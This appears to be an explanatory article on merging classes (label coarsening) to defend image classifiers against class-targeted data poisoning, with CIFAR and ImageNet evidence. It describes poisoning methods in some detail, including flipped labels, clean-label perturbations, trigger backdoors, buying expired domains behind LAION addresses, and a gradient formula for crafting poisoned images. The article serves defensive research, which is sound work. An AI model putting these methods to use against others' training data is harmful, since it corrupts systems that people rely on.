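# Merging classes as a defence against class-targeted data poisoning in image classification

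## What is class-targeted poisoning, and how does an image come to be learned under the wrong label?

Data poisoning is an attack in which somebody changes or adds training examples so that the trained model makes errors the attacker wants. Class-targeted poisoning is meant to make an image classifier misclassify a whole class, often as another class the attacker has chosen. For example, an attacker might make a traffic camera's classifier label trucks as cars. Trucks are then the source class and cars the target class. One defence, label coarsening, merges related classes before training, so that a truck mislabelled "car" still gets a correct label such as "vehicle". How well any defence works depends on how the model learns the wrong association, which attackers can cause in more than one way.

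An image classifier is a function with a great many adjustable parameters, written together as θ. It takes the pixels of an image and returns one label out of a fixed list. Training starts from n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), each an image and its label, and looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss, where the loss L is a number that grows as the model's output for an image moves away from the label:

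θ* = argmin over θ of (1/n) · Σ L(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ)

The formula does not take into account what an image really shows, so a photograph of a truck labelled "car" enters the sum exactly as a correct pair does, and training adjusts the parameters to fit it. The mislabelled photograph may even affect training more than a correct pair. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, point out that the usual training procedure, which updates the parameters on one small random batch at a time, gives more weight to examples that the model currently gets wrong. As long as the model still classifies the truck as a truck, its answer disagrees with the label "car" and training treats it as wrong.

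### How outsiders reach the training data

Much training data comes from strangers. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied datasets such as LAION-400M, which lists some 400 million web addresses with captions but contains no images. Anyone who trains on it has to download the images themselves. When the domain behind an address expires, a new owner can buy it and serve a different image under the old caption. At 2023 prices, $60 a year bought control of at least 0.01% of the images, or roughly 40,000. The buyer cannot edit the captions, but can mislabel leopards as lions by choosing domains with captions about lions and serving pictures of leopards.

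To test the consequences, Carlini and colleagues trained a model on a local copy of LAION-400M in which they had swapped 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset). In 60% of trials, the model misclassified one particular image as the class they had chosen. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already swapped images this way, and found none. Six of the ten datasets they examined now follow their recommendation on integrity checks, which let a downloader confirm that an image is the one originally listed.

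Hired annotators can also poison a dataset by mislabelling images, without altering the images themselves. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled the more than 14 million photographs in ImageNet, a standard dataset. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, observe that these workers are anonymous and that honest ones make many mistakes, so a colluding group could mislabel images without standing out.

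Research on shared public datasets usually assumes a somewhat more powerful attacker. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), the attacker can alter both image and label in some fraction of the dataset, but has no access to the training procedure, the network's architecture or the finished model. Poisoning differs from tampering with the model itself because the attacker can change only the data. Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary widely between papers, and an attack designed with full knowledge of the victim's network generally looks stronger than one designed without it.

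### False labels, altered images and triggers

The simplest way to teach a model a wrong association is to mislabel its training data. The attacker gives images of the source class the target class's label and waits for someone to train on them. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) found that a few false labels can be enough, though it used acoustic data rather than photographs. Flipping 48 labels from "truck" to "car", 0.5% of the training set, made the model classify 95.7% of test trucks as cars. That percentage is a little misleading because trucks made up only about 3% of the data, so the attack mislabelled about one in six of them.

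An attack that uses false labels can be detected because people can see that the labels are wrong. Tsipras and colleagues hid 100 mislabelled images among 50,000 and ranked the whole set by the loss of a classifier trained on 1,024 trusted examples. About 20 of the 100 were among the 300 images with the highest loss.

Clean-label poisoning avoids the problem by slightly perturbing an image and leaving it with a label that a human would agree with. A network converts an image into internal features before it assigns a class, and pixel changes too small for a person to notice can change those features substantially. If a correctly labelled picture of a dog is perturbed so that its features are close to those of a certain fish, training teaches the network to label images with similar features "dog", including the fish. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019),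 the attacker cannot inspect the victim's network, so they craft the perturbations on substitute models trained on similar data. Related perturbations, applied across a dataset, produce unlearnable examples, from which a model learns little that works on clean images.

A trigger attack teaches the model to link the wrong label to an added mark instead of to the look of a class. In the standard version, the attacker adds a small pattern, such as a black-and-white square of 3 × 3 pixels, to the corner of some training images and relabels them all as the target class. The model learns to assign any image with the pattern to the target class, while still classifying ordinary images as usual. This learned response is called a backdoor. Tsipras and colleagues reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training images each, and found that 75 stamped and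 relabelled images were enough.

The three routes can be combined. When Tsipras and colleagues stamped only images that truly belonged to the target class, the backdoor usually failed. Even with a quarter of the class stamped, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes, because the model could classify the images by their content and relied little on the pattern. When they also perturbed the images to make the content harder to recognise, 75 images were enough to pass 50% for half the classes. Jha and colleagues built a backdoor from false labels alone. They used an optimisation procedure to pick 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels to flip, and left the training images unchanged. The model then assigned test trucks overlaid with a faint wave pattern to the chosen class 99.4% of the time, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.38% to 90.68%.

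False labels are the most direct of these methods for attacking a whole class. The attacker wants the model to misclassify every truck, including trucks photographed by people who don't know about the attack. A trigger would help only if someone could add it to those photographs too.

### What the attacker is trying to break

The word "targeted" causes confusion here because it usually describes an attack on the prediction for a single test point or a small fixed set of them. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) uses it in this sense. For example, a loan applicant might corrupt the training data so that the model approves that one loan. An attack on overall accuracy is called availability poisoning or indiscriminate poisoning. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards institute, has separate headings for availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning,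 but none at that level for attacks on a class.

A class attack must move the model's boundary for images that nobody has seen yet, usually without visibly harming the remaining classes, whereas an attack on one known image need only move the boundary around one point. The many high success rates reported against single images are therefore weak evidence about attacks on whole classes. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) also argues that the averages usually reported hide how much easier some test images are to flip than others.

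Two measures keep these goals apart. Per-class accuracy is the share of a class's test images that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's intended test images that the model misclassifies as intended. For source class s and target class t, with f(x) the model's answer and y the true label, it is

Pr[ f(x) = t | y = s ]

For a backdoor, Tsipras and colleagues define the attack success rate over all images outside the target class, with the trigger applied. The attack success rate can differ from the drop in accuracy. If a model recognised 80 of 100 test trucks before an attack and 30 after it, its accuracy on trucks has fallen by 50 points. If it now labels 45 of the trucks "car" and the other 25 misread trucks as other classes, the attack success rate is 45%.

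Neither figure need affect overall accuracy much, because overall accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies, weighted by each class's share of the test set. In a balanced test with 100 classes, a model that goes from classifying every leopard correctly to getting every leopard wrong loses one percentage point of overall accuracy. *Poisoned Acoustics* gives the general bound that the collapse of a class making up a fraction β of the data can lower overall accuracy by at most β. (Here β must be the class's share of the test data, and the bound excludes any damage to other classes.) Trucks make up about 3% of the data, and the paper calculates a possible loss of 2.9 points. Measured accuracy was 87.6% both before the attack and after 48 flipped labels, and 86.4% after 192, so an owner who checked only overall accuracy would have had no reason to investigate.

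### Zhao and Lao's class-oriented attacks

*Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Zhao and Lao, 2020) describes attacks that target classes, with two possible goals. The first is to make the model assign every input to a single "supplanter" class, as when a military classifier mistakes birds and planes for missiles. The second is to ruin accuracy on a single "victim" class while sparing the rest, so that the same classifier misses missiles but otherwise works normally.

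In both cases the owner takes a network trained on clean data and retrains it on a small new set. The attacker can add images to that set and choose their labels. In the main threat model, the attacker also knows the learning algorithm, its settings and the clean data, though Zhao and Lao say that knowing the architecture and the pre-trained weights is enough.

The poisoned images come out of a short calculation on the network's logits, the raw scores it gives each class before it converts them to probabilities. For the supplanter attack, the attacker starts from an ordinary image x of some other class. Let fₒ(x) be the logit of its true class and fₛ(x) that of the supplanter. The attacker changes the pixels by

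x ← x − ε · sign( ∇ₓ[ λ · fₛ(x) − fₒ(x) ] )

where ∇ₓ gives the direction in which each pixel affects the bracket, ε is the size of the step and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The step raises the score of the true class and lowers that of the supplanter. The attacker may repeat it several times, keeping the pixels within their valid range, and then gives the image the supplanter's label. The outcome is, for instance, an unusually frog-like frog labelled "deer". Zhao and Lao reason that an image with no trace of deer in it forces the network to stretch the boundary of "deer" as far as it will go.

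Damaging only one class takes more care, because poisoned images from a single class tend to disturb the others too. The attacker therefore picks equal numbers of images from every class. The attacker alters the victim class's images as just described and gives them a false label. Images from the other classes keep their true labels and are altered only to raise the score of their own class, which keeps retraining from disturbing those classes. Because this attack uses wrong labels as well as altered images, its results are not evidence about clean-label attacks.

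Zhao and Lao tested the attacks on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The starkest results came from the supplanter attack on ImageNet, which cut the share of images the network classified correctly on its first answer from 74.87% to 6.73% and raised the share of images from other classes assigned to the supplanter by 85.60 percentage points. But the retraining set in that test was a single poisoned image shown repeatedly, a stress test that is unlikely to occur by accident. On CIFAR-10, retraining on 1,000 images, half of them poisoned, raised the network's error rate from about 19% to 55.42%. Flipping labels without altering the images raised it to 30.14%.

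The victim attack is closer to class-targeted poisoning as defined above. On CIFAR-10 the victim was "truck" and the false label "airplane", again with 1,000 retraining images. The table gives the loss of per-class accuracy in percentage points. (Zhao and Lao's printed formula has the opposite sign, but their tables count losses as positive.)

| Share of retraining set poisoned | Truck, altered images | Worst-hit other class, altered images | Truck, labels flipped only |
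|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.89 | 3.47 | 1.83 |
| 20% | 15.79 | 3.37 | 3.20 |
| 30% | 28.60 | 5.91 | 5.03 |
| 40% | 38.10 | 6.43 | 5.84 |
| 50% | 51.14 | 5.27 | 8.01 |

Of the classes not under attack, "deer" lost the most every time. At 50%, the average change across all ten classes was a loss of about 5.5 points, so an attack that made the network misclassify half its test images of trucks would look like a moderate drop in quality to someone who saw only the average. On ImageNet, with 100 poisoned images added to 1,000 clean ones, the victim class lost 62 points. Losses in other classes stayed low, though Zhao and Lao found them harder to control than on CIFAR-10.

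Plain label flipping can do more damage than the last column shows, because those runs used a very small learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. At ten times that rate, flipped labels alone lowered "truck" by 41.30 points, compared with 65.90 for the altered images. The gap between the two methods depends heavily on how the owner retrains.

The truck figures count trucks that the network stopped recognising, regardless of which wrong label it gave them. A truck classified as an airplane therefore counts the same as one classified as a frog, although that difference is central to a defence that merges related classes.

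These experiments are now old. The CIFAR-10 network was about 81% accurate before the attack, which was modest even then, and poison made up half of the retraining set, which is a large share. The experiments showed that an attacker could badly damage accuracy on one class with little effect on neighbouring classes, but they can't be used to estimate success rates against a present-day model trained from scratch.

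### CIFAR-100, a dataset with two levels of labels

CIFAR-10 has no official grouping of its classes, but the related dataset CIFAR-100 does, which makes it the natural choice for studying merging. According to the dataset page of Alex Krizhevsky, who made both datasets with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, CIFAR-100 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in 100 classes, each with 500 training and 100 test images. Every image has a fine label for its class and a coarse label for its superclass. There are 20 superclasses, each containing five classes. For example, "large carnivores" contains bear, leopard, lion, tiger and wolf, and "household furniture" contains bed, chair, couch, table and wardrobe.

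The groups are based more on common sense than on any principle. Krizhevsky admits that mushrooms are not really fruit or vegetables and that bears are not really carnivores. Vehicles are split between two superclasses, one with "bus" and "pickup truck" and the other with "streetcar" and "tractor".

Poisoning rates look different depending on whether they are measured against the whole training set or one class. A fine class is 1% of the training set, so 75 poisoned images are 0.15% of the whole but 15% of a single class. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, Jha and colleagues drew the source images from an entire superclass, which has 2,500 training images. Flipping 1,000 labels gave their backdoor an 82.2% success rate on one network, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 78.96% to 77.61%.

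## What does merging classes do to a mislabelled image?

Merging classes needs a grouping, which is a function g that assigns each fine class to exactly one superclass. In CIFAR-100, for example, g(leopard) = large carnivores and g(rabbit) = small mammals. Label coarsening applies g to every label in the training set.

Some of those labels may be false. Suppose that an image shows class y but carries the label y′. Merging turns its label into g(y′), whereas its correct superclass is g(y). The false label therefore becomes correct exactly when

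g(y′) = g(y)

A leopard labelled "lion" meets this condition, but a leopard labelled "rabbit" does not. The owner does not need to know which images are mislabelled, or whether any are, because they apply the same rule to the whole dataset. Merging changes only the labels, so if the attacker has also altered the pixels, those alterations remain.

Whether a mistake meets the condition depends on how the classes are grouped. Krizhevsky's list splits vehicles between two superclasses, so merging corrects a bus labelled "bicycle" but not a bus labelled "streetcar", even though a bus is easier to mistake for a streetcar.

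### How many labels stay wrong

Counting the wrong labels in a whole dataset takes a table of how often each class carries the label of each other class. Such tables are common in research on label noise, which mostly deals with accidental errors. In the notation of Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning with Label Noise*, Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an image of true class i carries the label j. If πᵢ is the share of class i in the dataset, the share of wrong labels before merging is

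W = Σᵢ πᵢ · Σ Tᵢⱼ, with the inner sum over all j ≠ i

After merging, a label counts as wrong only if it belongs to a different superclass:

W′ = Σᵢ πᵢ · Σ Tᵢⱼ, with the inner sum over all j for which g(j) ≠ g(i)

The second formula omits every false label in the same superclass as the true label. It adds none, because a correct fine label always gives a correct superclass, so merging can never increase the number of wrong labels.

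Both formulas use only the averages for each class, so they also hold when an attacker picks particular leopards to mislabel. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, call errors instance-dependent when their probability varies with the image as well as its class. The attacker's choice of images can change how much damage the false labels do, but not how many of them merging corrects.

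The table below applies the formulas to CIFAR-100, with its 500 training images per class. All the figures are arithmetic, not measurements.

| False labels | Wrong before merging | Wrong after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 50 leopards labelled "lion" | 10% of leopards | None |
| 50 leopards labelled "rabbit" | 10% of leopards | 10% of leopards |
| 20% of every class given a random other label | 20% of all images | 19.2% of all images |
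| 20% of every class given the next label in its superclass | 20% of all images | None |

In the "rabbit" case, one leopard in ten still has a false label after merging. The error rate falls from 10% to 2% only because the denominator is five times larger: the 50 leopards now labelled "small mammals" are a share of 2,500 large carnivores instead of 500 leopards. The mistakes also become harder to find by eye, because a mislabelled leopard is one in every 11 images labelled "rabbit" but only one in 51 labelled "small mammals".

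Merging also leaves most random errors in place. Each class has 99 others it could be mistaken for, and only four are in its own superclass, so merging corrects 4 in 99 of the false labels, or about 4%. In general, with K classes in equal groups of m, merging reduces a random error rate of p to p · (K − m)/(K − 1).

A common benchmark for methods that deal with noisy labels is at the other extreme. *Drainage* (2025), for example, changes some of each CIFAR-100 class's labels to the next class in its superclass, with the last class's labels going to the first, at rates from 20% to 45%. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) traces the procedure to a 2017 paper by Patrini and others and gives the example of beavers labelled as otters and otters as dolphins. Merging into the official superclasses would correct all these errors. The corresponding benchmark for CIFAR-10 relabels trucks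 as automobiles, birds as airplanes, deer as horses and cats as dogs. Merging those ten classes into animals and vehicles would correct all of these errors except the birds labelled as airplanes.

Researchers designed these error patterns for testing, so none of them predicts what an attacker would do. Human mistakes fall between the extremes. When Wei and colleagues paid people to label CIFAR-100, 40.20% of the fine labels and 25.60% of the superclass labels were wrong. Their superclasses differed slightly from the official ones.

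The share of wrong labels also differs from the attack success rate. If a network learned exactly how often each label goes with each kind of image, 50 "rabbit" labels among 500 leopards would still let it classify a typical leopard correctly as a large carnivore, with about 90% confidence. Real networks can do much worse, as *Poisoned Acoustics* found with sound recordings of trucks. So although W′ = 0 is a strong result, a small W′ above zero does not guarantee that attacks will rarely succeed.

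### Where in the process to merge

An owner can merge classes in the labels before training, in the loss during training, or in the model's outputs after training. The choice affects whether the false fine label ever influences the model.

The simplest way to merge classes is to relabel the data before training. The owner replaces each pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) with (xᵢ, g(yᵢ)) and trains a network with 20 outputs instead of 100. An image of a leopard then gives the same training pair whether it was labelled "lion" or "leopard". If the attacker changed only labels, and every false label belongs to the same superclass as the true one, the merged dataset is identical to the one the owner would have had without the attack. The trained model is then also the same, apart from the randomness of training.

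The drawback of that guarantee is that the merged dataset no longer distinguishes leopards from lions. Fotakis, Kontonis and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning from Coarse Labels*, studied when a learner can recover fine classes from coarse labels. They require that different distributions of fine labels produce measurably different distributions of coarse ones. A single fixed grouping fails this condition, since a dataset of only leopards and a dataset of only lions would both be labelled "large carnivores". Their method works where the grouping varies from image to image, for instance because one annotator knows breeds of dog and another knows breeds of cat.

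The second option is to leave the network with its 100 outputs and merge inside the loss. If p(c) is the probability that the network gives to fine class c, the loss on an image labelled y′ is

L = −log Σ p(c), summed over all c for which g(c) = g(y′)

The loss depends on the label only through g(y′), so changing "leopard" to "lion", which g merges into the same class, doesn't change the loss or any parameter update. This gives the same protection as relabelling.

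Suppose an image of a leopard is falsely labelled "lion", and the network currently gives leopard a probability of 0.5, lion 0.2, the other three large carnivores 0.1 in total and everything else 0.2. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61, and the update raises the score for "lion" and lowers the score for "leopard". The summed loss is only −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22, and the update raises the scores of all five large carnivores and lowers those of the other classes.

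This also means that the 100 outputs no longer have dependable meanings. *Fine-grained Classes and How to Find Them* (Grcić, Gadetsky and Brbić, 2024) shows that a small change in a fine class's probability has the same effect on the loss for every fine class under the given superclass. This loss alone can therefore only separate classes that belong to different superclasses. An output called "lion" might end up responding to leopards, or to any mixture of large carnivores.

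The summed loss has one technical disadvantage. With fine labels, training multiclass logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, cannot leave an optimiser stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the best solution. Fotakis and colleagues note that this guarantee disappears with coarse labels. Relabelling keeps the guarantee because it produces an ordinary problem with fewer classes. The difference hardly matters for deep networks, which lack the guarantee with any labels.

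### Merging only some of the labels

If an owner suspects an attack on leopards and coarsens only the leopard labels, training with the summed loss can bring back the mistake the owner is trying to prevent. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Arbor*, show that this loss describes the data exactly only when every class in a superclass is equally likely to have received the coarse label. Merging all the classes in the superclass satisfies this condition. If only leopards are coarsened, the loss on a leopard image depends on the total probability given to large carnivores, not on how it is divided among them, and only lions and tigers have fine labels to raise their scores. The model then tends to classify leopards as lions or tigers.

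Mohammad and Younis tested the problem by removing all the fine labels of one class in each superclass and 90% of the fine labels of the others. On datasets of cars, birds and aircraft, seven existing classifiers gave at most 17% of the images from the classes with no fine labels the right superclass and no fine label. The paper's own method, which adds a separate output for "unknown type", did so for 76–85%. On CIFAR-100, however, one of the existing classifiers reached 81%, about the same as the new method. These experiments used missing labels and no false ones, so they show a risk of selective merging but are little evidence of how an attacker could exploit it.

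Another compromise is to use both kinds of label for every image. Chen and colleagues train with the loss

L = (1 − α) · L(coarse) + α · L(fine)

where α = 1 is ordinary training. They regard the coarse label as the more reliable one because people confuse a tiger with a lion more easily than with a shark. On CIFAR-100 with 20% random errors, lowering α from 1 to 0.25 raised accuracy on the fine classes from 61.82% to 64.51%. With errors modelled on a trained network's own confusions, at a rate of 55%, it went from 39.72% to 44.42%. These are modest gains, and with 80% random errors the ordinary loss did slightly better. As long as α is above zero, a false "lion" label still pushes the model towards "lion", only less strongly. An attacker is also free to choose tigers and sharks.

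### Merging after training

The last option is for the owner to train on fine labels as usual and then add up the output probabilities within each superclass. As *United We Learn Better* (2021) points out, the sums are also a valid set of probabilities, because each fine class belongs to exactly one superclass. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) uses the same sums to let an image classifier give a broader class when it is unsure of the fine one. This approach is convenient because it works on an already trained model, keeps the fine labels available and lets the owner change the grouping later.

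However, it does nothing to keep the false label out of training. In *Conveyance*, Taha, Montavon and Körber (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with a 45% rate of label errors, all within superclasses. With ordinary training, these errors lowered accuracy on the fine classes from 70.14% to 41.03%. Summing would recover some of the lost accuracy, since a leopard classified as a lion counts as wrong among the 100 classes but correct among the 20 superclasses.

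In theory, summing could undo the damage completely. Suppose that for every image the network's outputs matched the exact frequency of each label on such images. The probabilities of the five large carnivores would then add up to the frequency of any large-carnivore label, which is also what a network trained on merged labels would learn:

P( g(Y′) = s | x ) = Σ P( Y′ = c | x ), summed over all c for which g(c) = s

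Here Y′ is the label given to an image x, whether correct or not, and s is a superclass. Under this assumption, all three ways of merging give the same superclass probabilities.

Real networks only approximate these frequencies, because they learn from limited data and can memorise individual labels. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* notes that the sums depend heavily on how reliable the fine probabilities are. There is some evidence from text classification that these sums can differ widely from direct predictions of the broad category. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, asked two systems to choose a broad category and compared the answers with the sums of their fine-label probabilities. The average disagreement, on a scale from 0 (full agreement) to 1, ranged from 0.219 to 0.689 depending on the system and dataset. Joy did not use images or poisoned data, and put both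 questions to the same system instead of training it twice. The numbers therefore do not carry over to merged image classes, but they suggest that it would be unwise to assume summing and relabelling are equivalent.

Relabelling is therefore the safer choice for anyone who is training a new model and does not need the fine classes. Summing is mainly useful when the model already exists or the owner also needs its fine-class predictions.

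### Sum first, then choose

Anyone who merges classes after training also has to do the steps in the right order. Suppose a model gives an image a probability of 0.25 for lion, 0.25 for tiger and 0.30 for rabbit, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other superclasses. If the owner takes the most probable fine class and then looks up its superclass, the answer is "small mammals". If the owner first sums the probabilities within each superclass, large carnivores have 0.50 and small mammals 0.30, so the answer is "large carnivores".

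Poisoning can make the most probable fine class fall outside the most probable superclass. A clean model might give a blurry leopard 0.60 for leopard and 0.40 for rabbit. If false "lion" labels move half of the leopard probability to lion, the poisoned model gives leopard 0.30, lion 0.30 and rabbit 0.40. Rabbit is then the most probable fine class, even though the attacker never used that label. Looking up rabbit's superclass would place the image outside the large carnivores, although the attack only confused classes within that group. Summing the probabilities within each superclass first still gives large carnivores 0.60.

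An owner who also wants a fine class can pick the most probable superclass and then the most probable class within it, as *A hierarchical loss and its problems when classifying non-hierarchically* (2017) does. This does not always select the most probable fine class overall. Joy gives an invented example in which two superclasses have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The best class in the first has 51% of its superclass's probability, or 0.2805 overall, and the best class in the second has 90%, or 0.405. Picking the superclass first therefore selects the less probable class.

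The fine-class prediction also remains the weak part of this procedure when labels are poisoned. The model would correctly place the blurry leopard among the large carnivores, but it would have no better basis for labelling it a leopard than a lion.

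## How often do wrong labels stay inside a group of related classes?

How much merging helps against false labels depends on the share that stay inside the right superclass, which is 1 − W′/W in the notation above. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests the defence directly by poisoning a training set, merging its labels, training a network and measuring the attack success rate.

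Jha and colleagues used the superclasses of CIFAR-100 to choose source images for their attack, but did not try merging as a defence. The closest to a direct test is *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023), which merged ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232, 85, 37 and finally 17 before training. Robustness fell slightly at 232 classes and did not fall noticeably again until 17. However, the training data contained no poison, and the paper measured robustness after fine-tuning the networks on another task.

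The remaining evidence is indirect. Some of it concerns mistakes by human annotators, which are at least wrong labels in a training set. The rest concerns a trained network's errors at test time. These errors are only a proxy for poisoned labels, because they show which classes the network confuses, whereas an attacker who controls a label can choose any class.

### Mistakes by paid annotators

In the labels that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR-100, about 15% of all fine labels were wrong but inside the right superclass, and about 25% were outside it. Merging would therefore correct roughly 36% of the annotators' errors, compared with about 4% of random errors. Human mistakes clearly favour related classes, but most fall outside the right superclass.

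The 36% may be a little low. Annotators sometimes gave an image a label that was valid but not the official one. The most common case was a photograph of a man holding a flatfish, which CIFAR-100 labels "flatfish" and many annotators labelled "man". Wei and colleagues count "man" as an error here, and the error crosses superclasses. Their procedure may also have lowered the figure, since workers had to choose a superclass before they saw its fine classes. Anyone who chose the wrong superclass had to go back to reach the correct label.

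Some of the crossings come from the grouping itself. Annotators confused snakes with worms in about 20% of the images of either, and they often mixed up foxes with wolves and sharks with whales. Krizhevsky's official list separates all three pairs: snakes are reptiles and worms are invertebrates, foxes are medium-sized mammals and wolves are large carnivores, and sharks are fish and whales are aquatic mammals. Cockroaches and beetles, another commonly confused pair, are both insects, so merging would correct those errors. (Because Wei and colleagues used slightly different superclasses, the 36% is only approximate for Krizhevsky's list.)

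Wei and colleagues also collected three labels for every CIFAR-10 training image. Annotators confused trucks and automobiles far more often than they confused other classes, and when they mislabelled an animal, they usually chose another animal. Grouping the classes into animals and vehicles would suit these errors well, although the paper does not report what share of them it would correct.

### Benchmarks that keep errors inside a superclass

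A search for evidence on merging will soon turn up many papers that use the benchmark described earlier, in which every wrong CIFAR-100 label stays inside its superclass. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, along with a method that corrects the training loss using the probability that each class receives each wrong label.

Later papers vary the details. *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) swaps labels between two randomly chosen classes in each superclass. *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) keeps the original circular order, at error rates of 20% and 40%. *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* (2025) flips labels at random within each superclass to test image generators instead of classifiers.

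Merging would also correct every error in these versions, because their designers kept each wrong label inside the correct superclass. For the same reason, the benchmarks can't show how often real errors stay inside a superclass, though they are useful for comparing methods that keep the fine classes. The 36% from human annotators is a much better guide, at least for accidental errors.

### Mistakes by trained networks

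In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Ma, Virmaux and colleagues measured how often a network that gets the fine class wrong still gets the superclass right. They divided the CIFAR-10 classes into six animals and four vehicles, and used the official superclasses for CIFAR-100. They trained the networks on clean, unmerged labels.

They tested the networks on ordinary images and on images altered by a test-time attack, which makes small changes to the images shown to a trained network and doesn't affect training. The attack was untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. It took 20 small steps, each in the direction that made the true class less likely, and could change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. The table gives the share of fine-class errors that stayed inside the right superclass for a network trained in the standard way.

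| Dataset | Random guess at the superclass | Ordinary images | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 84.46% | 80.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 33.71% | 36.80% |

The chance levels that Ma and colleagues give are slightly too high. They should be about 47% and 4%, because a network that gets the fine class wrong can't have chosen the correct class, which leaves one fewer option in the right superclass.

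Merging appears far more effective on CIFAR-10, largely because with only two big groups, a wrong label often falls in the same group by chance. Relative to chance, errors on CIFAR-100 are much more concentrated within superclasses. A typical error there is about 12 times as likely to go to any given class in the same superclass as to any given class outside it. Most errors would still cross superclass boundaries after merging, because far more classes lie outside each superclass than inside it.

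The 36.80% figure is doubtful because, elsewhere in the same paper, the attacked network labels 0.01% of CIFAR-100 images with the right fine class and 24.89% with the right superclass. Only about 25% of its errors therefore stayed inside the superclass. Ma and colleagues conclude that altering an image hardly changes the chance that a fine-class error is also a superclass error. This holds fairly well on CIFAR-10, but if 25% is the correct figure for CIFAR-100, the attack moved a noticeable share of errors out of the superclass, even though it was not designed to.

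Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, also found that wrong labels tended to be related classes, in this case for networks trained on attacked images to resist attacks. On STL-10, a dataset of ten classes much like CIFAR-10's, such a network almost never mistook an attacked image of a dog for a truck. They conclude that few errors happen between classes from different superclasses. This is true of most individual pairs, but CIFAR-100 has so many such pairs that their rare confusions can add up to a majority of the errors.

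### ImageNet and the size of a group

ImageNet's 1,000 classes form a deep hierarchy, so researchers can use it to compare groups of very different sizes. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) started with 19,025 images that seven networks all classified correctly. They altered the images to fool one network and kept those that also fooled another, which gave them 289,244 successful attacks. They then checked whether each wrong answer was in the same collection (a branch of the hierarchy, such as birds or felines) as the true class.

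The right-hand column below gives the calculated share of wrong answers that would stay inside the group if each were chosen at random from the other 999 classes.

| Collection | Classes | Errors that stayed inside | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 410 | 90.0% | 40.9% |
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |

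Errors stay inside larger groups more often partly because those groups contain more of the possible wrong labels. An attacked image of one dog breed can be mislabelled as any of 129 other canine classes and stay inside its group, while an image of a lion has only 12 other feline classes. A single group of all 1,000 classes would contain every error but give the owner no information. A high percentage of errors staying inside a group is therefore weak evidence for the grouping unless the group is also small enough to be useful.

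Errors on felines stayed inside the group about 43 times as often as chance would predict, compared with about twice as often for organisms. But if an owner merged all the felines, nearly half of these errors would still cross the boundary. Group size is also not the only factor, since 53.1% of errors on snakes stayed inside the group, a different share from hoofed mammals, which also have 17 classes.

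Dogs heavily influence the figures for the largest collections, because ImageNet has unusually many dog breeds and 36% of the successful attacks on organisms began with a canine image. Ozbulak and colleagues also report that man-made objects stayed inside their collections considerably less often than organisms did, so the encouraging figures for animals may not apply for an owner who wants to protect trucks or road signs.

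One of the two methods used in these attacks could change a pixel by up to 38 levels out of 255, much more than the 8 in Ma and colleagues' tests. The attacks also provide little evidence about an attacker who wants a particular result. An image designed to reach a chosen class on one network rarely reaches the same class on another, so the wrong answers mostly show which classes images end up in when the attacker can't control the outcome.

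### When the attacker chooses the class

An average such as 36% is not the share of a poisoning attack that merging would remove. When every false label goes from one source class to one target class, merging corrects all of them or none, as with the leopards labelled "lion" and "rabbit". Accidental errors tend to occur between classes that look alike, but an attacker can choose a target class that looks nothing like the source, such as "rabbit" for leopards.

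Ma and colleagues show how much this choice matters at test time, using an attack that counts as successful only if it moves an image out of its true superclass. For each image, the attack tries the fine classes outside that superclass one at a time, up to 95 of them on CIFAR-100. It starts from a slightly randomised copy of the image and repeatedly changes the pixels, within a permitted limit, to make the candidate class more likely. It stops as soon as the network predicts the candidate class, and fails only if no candidate works.

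The attack succeeded against standard networks on every CIFAR-10 image and on every image in a random sample of 1,000 CIFAR-100 test images. On CIFAR-100, it did so even when limited to changing each pixel by at most 4 levels. Under the untargeted attack, the same CIFAR-10 network had kept about 80% of images in the right superclass, but only because that attack was not designed to move them out of it.

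The attack succeeded less often against networks trained on attacked images. With the 8-level limit and 20 steps, its success rate fell to 28.0% on CIFAR-10 but was still 75.4% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure probably overstates the attack's effect, since that network already put about 30% of unaltered images in the wrong superclass.

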